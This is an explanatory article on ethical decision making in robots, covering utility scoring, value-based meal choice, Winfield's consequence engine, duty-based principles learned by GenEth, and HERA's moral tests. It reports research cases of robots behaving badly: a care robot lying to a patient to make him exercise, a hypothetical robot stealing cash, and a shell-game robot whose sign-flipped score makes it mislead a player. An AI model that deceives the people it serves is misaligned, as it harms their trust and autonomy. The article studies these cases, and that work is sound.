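# Ethical decision making and action selection in robots: principles, values and social norms as criteria for behaviour

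## What action selection is and what ethical decision making adds to it

Ethical decision making in robots means choosing a robot's actions by standards other than success at the assigned task, chiefly principles, values and social norms. It is part of a field known by several names, including machine ethics and machine morality. Engineers took up the subject because increasingly autonomous machines can harm people, and philosophers did so partly to find out whether a theory of ethics can run as a program. Ethical decision making builds on an older technical problem, action selection, which is choosing what to do next from the actions available. Researchers disagree about how much ethics changes that problem, and some hold that the ethical decisions are never the robot's.

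### How a robot selects an action

*Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) defines action selection as the task of resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives, or simply deciding "what to do next". Both animals and machines face this task. A robot senses its surroundings, generates options, compares them, picks one and acts on it. Because the action changes the surroundings, the robot then repeats these five steps.

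Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, describe LIDA, a computational model of human cognition that covers the process from collecting sensory data to selecting the next action. Each cycle consists of sensing, attending and acting, and Wallach and colleagues estimate that people complete five to ten cycles a second. Longer deliberation consists of many such cycles in sequence.

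Suppose a user asks a home robot to fetch her glasses from the bedroom. A bathroom with a door at each end lies on the way, and someone else is in it. The robot's planner, the part that turns a goal and observations into a sequence of actions, generates four options.

| Option | Time | Glasses fetched? | Effect on the person in the bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the bathroom | 20 seconds | Yes | The robot comes in unannounced |
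| Knock and wait | 45 seconds | Yes | A knock, then the robot passes through with their consent |
| Go round | 70 seconds | Yes | None |
| Decline | None | No | None |

To compare these options, the robot needs a measure. Task utility is a number for how well an action serves the assigned task, for example by speed, cost or success. Suppose it is the negative of the seconds taken, and declining gets the lowest score because the glasses never arrive. The three routes then score −20, −45 and −70, so the robot drives through the bathroom. It does this without malfunctioning, because the score doesn't account for the person in there.

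Brains may select actions through a similar competition. Prescott and colleagues repeat four criteria that Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney proposed in 1999 for a part of the brain that selects actions. It must receive internal and external cues, work out how urgent each available action is, resolve conflicts by that urgency, and allow the winning action while blocking the others. These criteria describe how available actions compete, but not whether the winning action is acceptable to anyone else.

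### What "the right action" means

Researchers on action selection use "the right action" in a narrower sense than a moral philosopher would. In *How to Do the Right Thing*, Maes (1989) means the action that best serves the agent's current goals. She treats an agent as a collection of competence modules, each responsible for one small skill. The modules activate and inhibit one another, and the choice of action emerges from these interactions, with activation building up in the modules most relevant to the agent's current goals and sensor readings.

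Maes's later overview of the field, *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, describes the problem as how an agent can decide what to do next so as to make progress towards several goals that change over time. Maes requires only that the agent's choices be good enough. A robot that surveys offices meets this standard if it finds its charging station before the battery dies and gets enough of the survey done, even by roundabout paths.

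In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical reward signal. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, the robot learns a number $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and then always chooses the best action, with earlier rewards counting for more than later ones. It picks the action with the highest $Q$, apart from occasional random trials. Whoever writes the reward signal therefore decides what counts as the right action for that robot.

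Action selection can take other people into account indirectly. Maes cites McFarland's proposal to judge an agent by whether it fills a market niche, and few households would keep a robot that intrudes on them. She accepts that the proposal is ultimately right but finds it of little use for comparing designs.

Maes's agents already weigh conflicting goals against each other. Ethical decision making would add considerations that are not among the agent's goals, such as the comfort of a person uninvolved in its task. An engineer could make that comfort another goal, but whether doing so would leave anything out is one of the main points in dispute.

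### The definition, and the complaint behind it

*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) defines ethical decision making as "action selection under conditions where principles, values, and social norms play a central role", because these help determine which responses are acceptable. Wallach and colleagues had written almost the same sentence in 2010, but their list began with "constraints". A constraint rules out an option however well it scores, so the 2017 list omits the one term that plainly names a limit. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) then applied the shorter definition to robots.

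In both versions, ethical decision making is a kind of action selection rather than a separate faculty. Wallach and colleagues argue that many moral decisions need only the mechanisms used for decisions in general, though some may need additional ones. Their account is a design proposal that has not yet been tested by experiment. LIDA was only partly built when they wrote, and they concede that nobody could tell whether a complete version would show moral acumen without building and testing it.

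They also apply ethics to more than hard cases. Values show up in habits and quick reactions as well as in deliberation, and the bathroom door case is a quick reaction. A moral dilemma is a situation in which every available option violates some value, principle or norm. The bathroom door case is not one, because going round delays the user by fifty seconds but wrongs nobody.

Cranefield and colleagues work with belief-desire-intention agents, programs that hold ready-made plans for each goal and choose among them while running. Alongside their definition, they complain that in practice the programmer often fixes this choice beforehand. The programmer may put the plans in a set order in a file, or build in a criterion that usually optimises utility, resources or time.

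In the errand with the glasses, if the file lists the bathroom route first, the robot goes in no matter who is there. If it lists the longer route first, the robot goes around the bathroom every night, even when it is empty. The time criterion produces the result already described. Cranefield and colleagues grant that such methods usually work for an agent whose goals all belong to one type of situation. Problems arise with a companion robot that has several unrelated jobs, because different interactions call for different criteria, and long-term and short-term considerations may conflict. Their example is a person on a diet who eats cake on his birthday. This can be a sensible balance between enjoyment and health, and walking to the shop for the cake instead of driving would make it better.

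Dignum and colleagues give the example of a caretaker robot that should respect its user's privacy and freedom of choice, and should also keep the user safe and healthy by following the doctor's care plan. In 2018 they knew of no standard way to ensure that a robot's decision-making architecture takes such considerations into account.

The complaint is about rigidity as much as ethics. A considerate programmer can order the plans in an ethically decent way for every circumstance she foresees, but not for a household she has never met. The order also doesn't include any reasons that would help the robot with a case she left out.

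### Values, principles, norms and social norms

A value is something that people consider worth promoting or protecting across many situations, such as health or privacy. Cranefield and colleagues describe values as generic, so that eating well, exercising and avoiding stress all count towards health, and as a basis for comparing options, so that salad ranks above pizza on health. In their example of a robot that orders and serves meals for an elderly user, health is relevant both to the choice of dish and to whether somebody walks or drives to collect the food. Drawing on psychological research, they report that people share a common base of values and differ mainly in the priority they give to each.

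A principle is a general test of right action, such as "do not use harm as a means". Suppose a care robot has to get a patient to take his tablets. Withholding his supper until he swallows them might work well, but the principle rules it out because it uses harm to get him to comply. Philosophers disagree about which general principles are true, if any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* contrasts utilitarianism with Kantianism, and both with the view that there are only particular moral truths. Some engineers try to avoid this dispute by starting with cases on which people agree. The project website Machine Ethics describes a procedure that collects such cases, identifies the duties at stake, and uses the cases to derive a principle for balancing those duties when they conflict.

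A norm is a statement that something is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in given circumstances. Dignum and colleagues give the everyday example of a robot that helps a customer order a pizza. The robot should let the customer choose the pizza but not how much to pay, because the price tag sets the amount, together with the norm that whoever takes goods out of a shop pays what the tag says.

A social norm is a norm that members of a community mostly follow and also demand that others follow. Both conditions come from *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper on what robots would need to fit into human communities. Many people take milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do, so this is only a widespread preference. People do expect each other to queue for coffee, so a robot that fetches one has to join the queue but doesn't have to add milk. When a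 community's norms change, people sometimes keep insisting on a rule that fewer and fewer of them follow. The definition doesn't require punishment, because a norm may hold in a community that has never needed to punish anyone for breaking it.

In the same paper, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that people follow the instruction and demand it of each other, and tries to follow it for that reason. If the longer way round took fifteen seconds instead of seventy, the robot that counts only seconds would leave the person in the bathroom in peace, but it would not be complying with the norm, because it would have chosen that route only for being faster.

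A value such as dignity or fairness applies in far more contexts than a typical norm. When researchers asked people which prescriptions apply in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named were specific to the scene. But people often adopt norms for the sake of values. Cranefield and colleagues use the philosopher van de Poel's hierarchy, which runs from values through norms to design requirements. In the glasses example, the hierarchy would run from privacy, to "do not enter an occupied bathroom without permission", to a sensor that can tell whether anyone is inside.

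### Where ethical considerations enter the cycle

Ethics can affect which actions a robot considers, before it compares them. Seth, Bryson and Prescott's *General introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on action selection, divides the problem into what constitutes an action and how agents select actions. A planner that searches only for routes can find the one through the bathroom and the one around it, but not "knock and wait", because knocking is not a route. Attention also affects which actions are considered. In LIDA, the part of the situation that wins the competition for attention calls up stored actions whose contexts match it, so a robot that registers the nearest door but not the person behind it has nothing to prompt it to knock. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes prescriptions as generating their own goals, which could add "knock first"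 to the robot's options. Engineers can also change the robot's surroundings. Dignum and colleagues mention environments so regulated that the robot never meets a moral dilemma, and a bathroom door that locks robots out would be a small example.

The robot may then have to discard options that a principle or norm in force rules out. The remaining options are permissible. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, observe that designers of systems with many interacting agents tend either to make prohibited actions unavailable or to give the agent a set of rules it must follow. They prefer agents that reason about the values the norms serve. For the robot with the glasses, a ban on walking in unannounced removes the 20-second option, so the robot knocks, which is the fastest option left. Comparing every path the planner considers with every norm it holds could quickly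 overwhelm the computer, so the robot has to narrow down which norms to consult.

The robot still has to rank the permissible options. Knocking disturbs somebody, going round keeps the user waiting another 25 seconds, and which is worse may depend on the hour and on who is in the bathroom. Ethical considerations can change the scores used for this ranking, and this can have much the same effect as a ban. If intrusion lowers a route's score by 60 points, the bathroom route falls from −20 to −80 and scores below both other routes. But if knocking and going round each took two minutes, the bathroom route would score highest again, whereas a robot that had ruled it out would still not enter.

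After the robot acts, it may owe people an explanation or an apology. The user who waited seventy seconds may ask why, and Dignum and colleagues hold that ethical behaviour in artificial agents must include explaining decisions as well as guiding them. If the robot entered because its sensor missed the occupant, it should back out and apologise. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that arises from breaking another obligation. Apologies and explanations are also actions, so the robot has to generate and select them in a later turn of the cycle. The need to explain also affects how the robot makes the original choice, since it can report only the reasons that its selection method has kept.

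The main views of ethical decision making emphasise different steps of this cycle. One view adds ethical considerations to the score, so it emphasises the ranking step, where the robot scores privacy as well as time. Another treats ethics as a limit on the options, so the robot rules some out and uses the score only to rank the rest. A third treats ethical conduct as a socially accountable practice and mostly emphasises the first and last steps, recognising what the household expects and answering for the result. Others place the decision with the people who design, sell and use the robot. Dignum and colleagues call robots artefacts and reserve moral agency for humans and their corporations, though they still want robots that can reason about values.

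## Ethics as a richer way of scoring options

The robot that drove through an occupied bathroom to fetch a pair of glasses took the route with the highest score. On one view of ethical decision making, the robot's method of choosing was sound, but its score was faulty because it measured time and left out the person inside. On this view, ethical choice is ordinary optimisation once the score includes everything that matters. The robot rates each option on each consideration, combines the ratings into a ranking and takes the top option.

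This view fits most easily with consequentialism. In their survey of 48 ethical machines, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) write that consequentialists call an action morally good if it maximises well-being or utility. But a score can also count duties kept and broken, so someone who rejects consequentialism can still think ethics belongs in the score.

### Why put ethics in the score

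In *What if*, Rolf and Crook argue for robots that take on goals their designers never planned for. They imagine an owner telling a household robot to get cash from the bank. The robot may have no concept of possession, because at home it is allowed to pick up any object its owner wants. If it can't work the cash machine, it might steal the money.

Rolf and Crook doubt that a list of rules could prevent this. Nobody can write rules in advance for every goal such a robot might form. Simple rules work badly when every option has bad consequences, and a longer list is harder to keep consistent. They therefore place ethics in the value function, the robot's estimate of how much future reward a situation will bring. The robot can apply that estimate to any goal, including one it formed itself. They call their proposal speculative and don't argue that anyone should build these robots.

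A score also allows for degrees. With a penalty of 60 points for intrusion and one point for each second, the robot fetching the glasses knocks. Suppose instead that the robot is carrying an inhaler to someone struggling to breathe, and the penalty for each second rises to three points. The bathroom route scores −120, knocking −135 and going round −210, so the robot goes straight in. The penalty for intrusion is the same in both cases, and most people would probably accept both results. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by philosophers and engineers, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) doubt that thinking in absolutes will work any better for machines than it does in human ethics.

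Cranefield and colleagues give two more reasons, consistency and explanation. If a robot judges all its tasks by the same few values, its decisions about food will be consistent with its decisions about transport. A user who knows those values can also predict and understand what the robot does without learning a separate rule for each situation. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) add that justifying an agent's decision requires a formal representation of the knowledge behind it, which a system based on machine learning may not readily provide. A table of values and numbers is such a representation, but it isn't yet an explanation that a user would find helpful. Cranefield and colleagues left the mechanism for producing explanations to future work.

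### The meal robot's values and plans

Cranefield and colleagues built the most explicit version of the view, for a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly user. They took the robot's values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values lead people to similar choices, and values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement and benevolence are opposites, because what is best for oneself is often not best for others. For example, an employer who pays low wages makes more profit at the workers' expense, but wages that are too high may bankrupt the firm and leave everyone worse off. People therefore have to balance opposed values, and how they do so depends on which values matter most to them.

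The robot's values form a tree whose root is its main value, supporting its user. The root branches into three of Schwartz's broad groups of values: self-enhancement, conservation (keeping things safe and stable) and self-transcendence (concern for others and the wider world). These branch into four concrete values: following the user's decision, the user's health, the user's wealth and sustainability. Each concrete value leads to a goal the robot can act on, namely a meal that is desired, healthy, cheap or sustainable.

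A second tree holds the robot's plans. To feed the user, the robot must choose a meal, prepare it and serve it. It can choose toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local company within walking distance, or pizza from a cheaper and less sustainable multinational that Cranefield and colleagues call "evil". The programmer annotates the steps with their effects on the four values. For example, choosing either pizza adds 20 to desire, and eating it subtracts 5 from health.

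The robot has to optimise the whole plan because the steps depend on one another. For example, a robot that has chosen pizza can't then defrost the frozen meal. Some effects also depend on chance. In good weather somebody walks to the local pizzeria, which adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability. In bad weather somebody drives, which adds 7 to sustainability and nothing to health. With a 50% chance of each, the robot uses the average, so the local pizza changes health by −5 + 2 = −3 and sustainability by +8.5.

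The robot also keeps track of how well each value is currently satisfied. Every value $v$ has a target $T(v)$ and a state $S(v)$. The state falls over time if nothing promotes the value, so a user who has gone without coffee for days has a low state for enjoyment. Each value also has a salience $\mathrm{sal}(v,g)$, a weight for how much it matters to the goal $g$. The robot chooses the plan that minimises

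$$\sum_{v} \mathrm{sal}(v,g)\times\big(\max\{T(v)-S(v),\,0\}\big)^2$$

where $S(v)$ is the state after the plan has had its effects. In words, the robot takes the shortfall in each value, squares it, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results.

Squaring gives priority to large shortfalls. With a target of 100, raising a value from 20 to 30 lowers the total by 1,500, while raising one from 80 to 90 lowers it by only 300. The "max" means that raising a value past its target does not lower the total any further. As a result, the robot's priorities change from day to day without anyone changing the weights. A person on a diet might get cake when enjoyment is far below its target and health is close to it.

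Cranefield and colleagues make the problem easier by not allowing opposing values to be important at the same time. But in many moral dilemmas, two opposing values are both important.

### Which meal wins

In the main example, all four values have a target of 100 and equal salience. Desire stands at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. The frozen meal changes these by +10, +10, −7 and +15, which gives 120, 60, 73 and 35. Desire is above its target, so it adds nothing to the total. The other three values fall short by 40, 27 and 65, and the squares of these shortfalls add up to 1,600 + 729 + 4,225 = 6,554. The table gives the same calculation for every meal, with a salience of 1 for each value. Its last column is a variation that is not in the paper.

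| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total, paper's case | Total, desire at 20 with salience 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | **6,554** | 31,054 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 | 35,766 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 | **27,521** |
| "Evil" pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 | 29,150 |

The lowest total wins, so the printed formula selects the frozen meal. But Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza, which the formula ranks third. A misprint in the state of desire is unlikely to explain this, because with equal salience desire would have to be below about −63 for the local pizza to win, and the other states in the example are all between 20 and 80. The program may have used settings other than the printed ones. The mismatch casts doubt only on this result, not on the method,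 which anyone can apply to other numbers.

The local pizza loses because the user's desire is already above its target, so her liking for pizza does not count. Suppose instead that she has eaten little she enjoys for weeks, so desire stands at 20 and the robot gives it a salience of 5. The local pizza now wins with a score of 27,521, the "evil" pizza is second, and the frozen meal is third with 31,054.

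Cranefield and colleagues also report that the frozen meal is best when all four values have equal current importance, meaning that salience times squared shortfall is the same for each. When wealth matters somewhat more than the rest and sustainability not at all, they report that the "evil" pizza is best because it saves money. However, it saves money only compared with the local pizza. The frozen meal is healthier and costs less than either pizza, so the "evil" pizza can rank above it only if desire matters a good deal. When wealth overrides everything else, the robot serves toast, which they describe as highly unhealthy.

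The model therefore changes what the robot optimises but not the method. Speed and cost no longer decide the choice alone, because wealth is now one of four values. But the robot still multiplies by weights, adds up the results and picks the option with the best total, just as it would if it were minimising delivery time. It never rules out a meal completely. A designer who doesn't want an elderly user to live on toast can raise the salience of health, which makes the robot less likely to choose toast, but some combination of states and weights will still select it. Whether any score can function as a flat prohibition is a separate and more technical question.

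Norms have only an indirect place in this model, through the values for whose sake people often adopt them.

### Scoring danger to another person

The meal robot looks up the effects of its actions in prewritten annotations. A robot can also predict those effects while it is running. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* says it is practical to start with consequences because a simulation can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that reasons from duty or virtue.

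Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built such a robot from an e-puck, a small wheeled research machine. They called it A, after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A second e-puck, H, represented the human. H drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles, but it could not detect the hole in front of it, a virtual 60 cm square in an arena of 220 by 180 cm.

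Every half second, A used what Winfield and colleagues call a consequence engine to simulate itself, H and the arena. It tried about 30 possible next moves, simulating ten seconds ahead for each. The researchers explain the scoring with a simpler case of four moves, in which a score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
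|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human. In the table, it chooses to move ahead and to the right, into the human's path, although two other moves would keep it perfectly safe.

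This rule puts the human's danger first and doesn't weigh it against the robot's. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, also describes the chosen move as the one with the lowest combined danger. Both methods select "ahead right" here, since its total is 8 and the others total 10 or 20. They would differ if the robot could save the human only by falling into the hole itself. The 2014 rule would send the robot in, but the combined danger of that move would be 10, the same as for standing still.

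On the real robots, the researchers combined the two concerns. A scored a grid of points in the arena by adding a pull towards its own goal to a stronger pull towards anyone in danger, and then took the predicted danger to every robot into account. They ran three sets of trials:

- **A alone.** A steered around the hole every time.
- **A and H.** A left its course, got in H's way and so caused H to turn aside. This worked in every run, though the paper doesn't state how many there were.
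- **A, H and a second stand-in, H2.** Both stand-ins headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. In the remaining 42% or so it saved neither.

In one failed run that the paper describes in detail, the scores favoured neither H nor H2, so A tried to rescue both and reached neither in time. Winfield later explained that A dithered because it could change its decision every half second. A's successes were partly luck, because the robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment. Sometimes A detected danger to one stand-in first and was already on its way when it detected danger to the other.

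The dithering is a fault of this design more than of scoring in general. Robot A kept no record of its last decision. An engineer could add a small penalty for changing course, but that would only make the robot stick with whichever stand-in it happened to pick. Winfield and colleagues could have written a rule for choosing between the two, but they deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should be based on ethical reasons rather than engineering ones.

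These trials show that the method can run in real time on simple hardware, with a laptop doing the simulation. They are weak evidence of how it would work in homes or streets, because the "humans" were robots that moved in straight lines and the only hazard was one the designers had programmed in. Winfield wrote in 2025 that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use. An article on the robotics site Robohub describes the consequence engine as a governor that inhibits bad actions and leaves the ordinary controller to choose among the rest, which is closer to limiting the options than to purely scoring them.

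### Changing one line of the score

If a robot's ethics lie entirely in how it scores its options, anyone who can edit the scoring can remove them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how easy this is in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They staged a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two floor markings served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One Nao humanoid robot played the human and set off towards a button without knowing which was correct. A second Nao knew the answer and acted as the assistant.

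About once a second, the assistant inferred from the player's direction of movement which button the player was heading for. It then considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It assumed that the player would follow its pointing. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up and scored each robot's position by

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(d-t)}}$$

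where $d$ is the distance from the incorrect button, $\beta = 10$ and $t = 0.25$. A robot standing on the incorrect button gets about 0.08, and the score rises towards 1 as it gets further away. This gives one number for the player, $q_h$, and another for the assistant, $q_e$. A single line of code then determines which number the assistant maximises.

| Version | Number maximised | What the assistant did |
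|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Waved and pointed to the correct button when the player was going wrong, and otherwise didn't interfere |
| Competitive | $q_e$ | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the player did |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Pointed to the incorrect button when the player was going right, and otherwise did nothing |

The aggressive version gained nothing from the player's loss. It needed only a minus sign.

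Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build, and that preventing misuse is a job for law and regulation because engineering can't do it. Any software can be altered for misuse, including a list of rules, but deleting a rule such as "do not enter an occupied bathroom" only makes a robot careless. The assistant in the shell game, by contrast, could predict what the player wanted and how the player would respond to advice, and the aggressive version used that ability to mislead the player. Scoring requires a robot to predict how its actions affect people, and the better it does this, the more harm it can do when somebody reverses the score.

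### Ranking actions by duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, score actions by the duties they satisfy or violate, rather than by danger as Winfield's robot does. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, one that binds unless another duty overrides it. They represent each action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much.

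*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), a set of slides on an eldercare robot, gives the numbers for six actions and seven duties at one moment in the robot's day. Three duties, including preventing harm, are at zero for every action. The table shows the other four, with a plain sum added for comparison.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy | Sum |
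|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the robot simply added up the numbers, then charging its battery, reminding the patient about medication and looking for a task would tie. The robot chooses to remind the patient because it ranks the actions by a principle it learned from examples.

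A program called GenEth learns the principle. Ethicists give it pairs of actions and identify the better action in each. For every duty, GenEth subtracts the worse action's number from the better one's. It begins with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other, and narrows it until it fits all the ethicists' judgements. The resulting principle is a list of conditions, and one action is preferable to another if it meets any of them.

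Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. Under one condition that GenEth learned from six cases, an action is preferable if it scores at least one point better on keeping to the speed limit and no more than one point worse on preventing imminent harm to people. When a driver is speeding with no excuse, taking control scores four points better on the speed limit and no worse on preventing harm, so the car takes over. When the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, taking control scores two points better on the speed limit but two points worse on preventing harm, so it does not meet the condition. Under another condition, the action that better prevents harm is preferable, so the driver stays in control.

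This differs from a weighted sum because, under the speed-limit condition, no gain in legal driving can make up for two points of harm. The method is still a form of scoring, since it compares all the actions and rules none out in advance. Anderson and Anderson regard that as its main strength. They argue that a robot that only checks whether actions are acceptable will avoid doing wrong but won't set out to help anyone.

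They describe a day in the work of an imagined eldercare robot, EthEl. A resident who is deep in conversation puts off taking his medicine. EthEl accepts this because respect for his autonomy outweighs the small benefit of taking the medicine on time. Later he ignores a second reminder. A doctor has said he will soon be in much pain without the medicine, so the duty to prevent harm now overrides the others, and EthEl informs a nurse. EthEl applies the same principle throughout the day to changing numbers.

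Anderson and Anderson had earlier built a prototype on a Nao robot. An overseer entered when the medicine was due, how much harm a missed dose could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the benefit. The robot used these to update its duty levels as time passed. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) later presented the approach in a virtual and a physical robot.

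To test the principles GenEth learned, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers (about 88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. This evidence is weaker than it appears because about 60% of the questions came from cases GenEth had learned from, and one of the ethicists, who agreed every time, worked on the project. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (about 85%).

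### Are the weights arbitrary?

Nothing in the meal example justifies a salience of 5 for desire. With desire at 20, any salience above about 2.3 leads to the local pizza, and any lower one leads to the frozen meal. The same complaint applies to the annotations, since nobody measured that pizza adds 20 points of desire or takes away 5 points of health. The objection is that if the numbers are arbitrary, the choice is too, even when the arithmetic is exact.

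Cranefield and colleagues would answer that the weights describe the user. They draw on research finding that a person's values stay fairly stable throughout life. On this account, a salience of 5 is a true or false claim about one person. This is a good reply in principle, but they didn't measure anybody's values. Their model takes the salience of each goal as given, and they tested it on an invented scenario.

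Anderson and Anderson have ethicists judge whole cases, and their program works out which differences between duties would produce those judgements, so nobody has to choose weights directly. They think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another, which makes disagreement less of a concern for them. They also say that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

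The quality of the principle then depends on the cases, and the six driving cases leave an obvious gap. Suppose one action keeps the car in its lane and hits an object, while another leaves the lane and avoids the object. The first does better on lane-keeping and the second does better on collisions. Either advantage is enough to make an action preferable, so each action ranks above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle, but somebody has to notice which cases are missing.

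Rolf and Crook propose that the robot learn its weights from the people around it. It would get an internal reward for social acceptance, so it would learto avoid behaviour that drives people away and repeat behaviour that pleases them. This would let it adapt to a community its designers had never seen, but it could also pick up that community's faults. Rolf and Crook cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and the Stanford prison experiment as evidence that people adopt unethical behaviour in some social settings, and they accept that their robot might do the same.

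A more general reply is that a robot without numerical scores still relies on weights. If a programmer lists the bathroom route first in a file, she has decided that saving the 25 seconds it would take to knock and wait matters more than somebody's privacy. A score at least makes that decision easier for other people to find and challenge, although who should have the final say over the weights is a separate dispute.

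Keeping robots out of contested decisions doesn't remove the problem either. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that not acting is also a moral choice, and that it gives up whatever good the machine would have done. Their example is driverless cars, which they expect would prevent many accidents. A society that keeps the cars off the road until ethicists agree on every case is choosing to accept those accidents because of its doubts.

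## Principles and norms as limits on the options

The meal robot never rules a meal out completely, however unhealthy it is. A rival view of ethical decision making holds that this method is mistaken, because some actions are wrong however useful they are. On this view, a robot should first work out which options are permissible and then look for the best of them. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe the worry behind this view in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. A robot that only optimises may choose an action that does considerable harm because the final goal scores so well.

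A ban on entering an occupied bathroom unannounced rules out the shortest route, so the robot fetching the glasses knocks, as it did under the penalty for intrusion. The two methods lead to different behaviour when more is at stake. When the robot had an inhaler to deliver, it drove straight in under the penalty, but under the ban it still knocks and loses 25 seconds.

A defender of limits can accept that result or say that the ban should have had an exception for emergencies. But she won't accept a ban that any large enough reward can override, because an engineer who raised the reward for fast deliveries could then disable the ban without noticing.

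There is also a practical reason to keep norms out of the score. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a care robot that reminds a woman to take her medication, helps her in and out of the shower and makes breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly is easy to write. But people expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot should let her linger over her coffee. Makarova and Abbas think a reward designed to balance all this is "full of pitfalls", and that it is better to state the norms directly.

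### Principles as tests of an action

Lindner and colleagues built HERA, a software library that checks actions against several moral principles. It represents each situation as a causal agency model, which lists the available actions and their possible consequences. Equations in the model specify which consequences follow from which actions or other consequences. The model also includes what the agent intends by each action and assigns whole-number utilities to actions and consequences. Each principle is a logical formula, and HERA calculates whether the formula is true of a given action.

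One of their cases is a care robot whose job is to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. He is very unmotivated, so the robot successfully motivates him with a lie, telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. In the model, the lie causes a false belief, the belief causes motivation, the motivation causes exercise, and the exercise causes good health. The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. The robot intends only the good health.

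The utilitarian test permits an action only if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4, and not lying scores −5, so the test requires the robot to lie.

The principle of double effect is a traditional account of why people sometimes accept harm as a side effect but not as a means. In HERA, an action passes only if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
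2. The agent doesn't intend anything bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

The lie fails only the condition about means. To test that condition, HERA sets the variable for the false belief to "false", leaves the robot's choice as it was, and recalculates everything else. Without the belief, Mr Smith has no motivation, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy. The robot is therefore using something bad to bring about something good, so the principle of double effect forbids the lie.

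Lindner and colleagues also include a Pareto test, which forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Lying is better for Mr Smith's health but worse for the truth of his beliefs, so this test permits both lying and not lying. The table gives the verdicts on acting in this case and two others.

| Action | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
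|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Throw the heaviest person off a sinking boat to save the other three | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Lie to Mr Smith | Permits | Forbids | Permits |

Double effect permits the crew to throw one man off the boat, although they seem to be using his death to save the others. HERA counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. If nobody throws the man overboard, the boat sinks and he drowns anyway, so throwing him overboard doesn't count as causing his death. Someone who finds this unconvincing will probably object to the definition of a cause and not to the principle.

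Double effect gives little protection to the person in the bathroom. The intrusion is a side effect, since the robot would fetch the glasses just as well if nobody minded. If fetching the glasses adds 2 points and the intrusion subtracts 1, all five conditions hold and the robot may drive in. The utilitarian test is no better as a limit, because it permits only the options with the highest total, which is the same as choosing by score. A household that wants the robot to respect its bathroom door therefore needs a specific norm for that.

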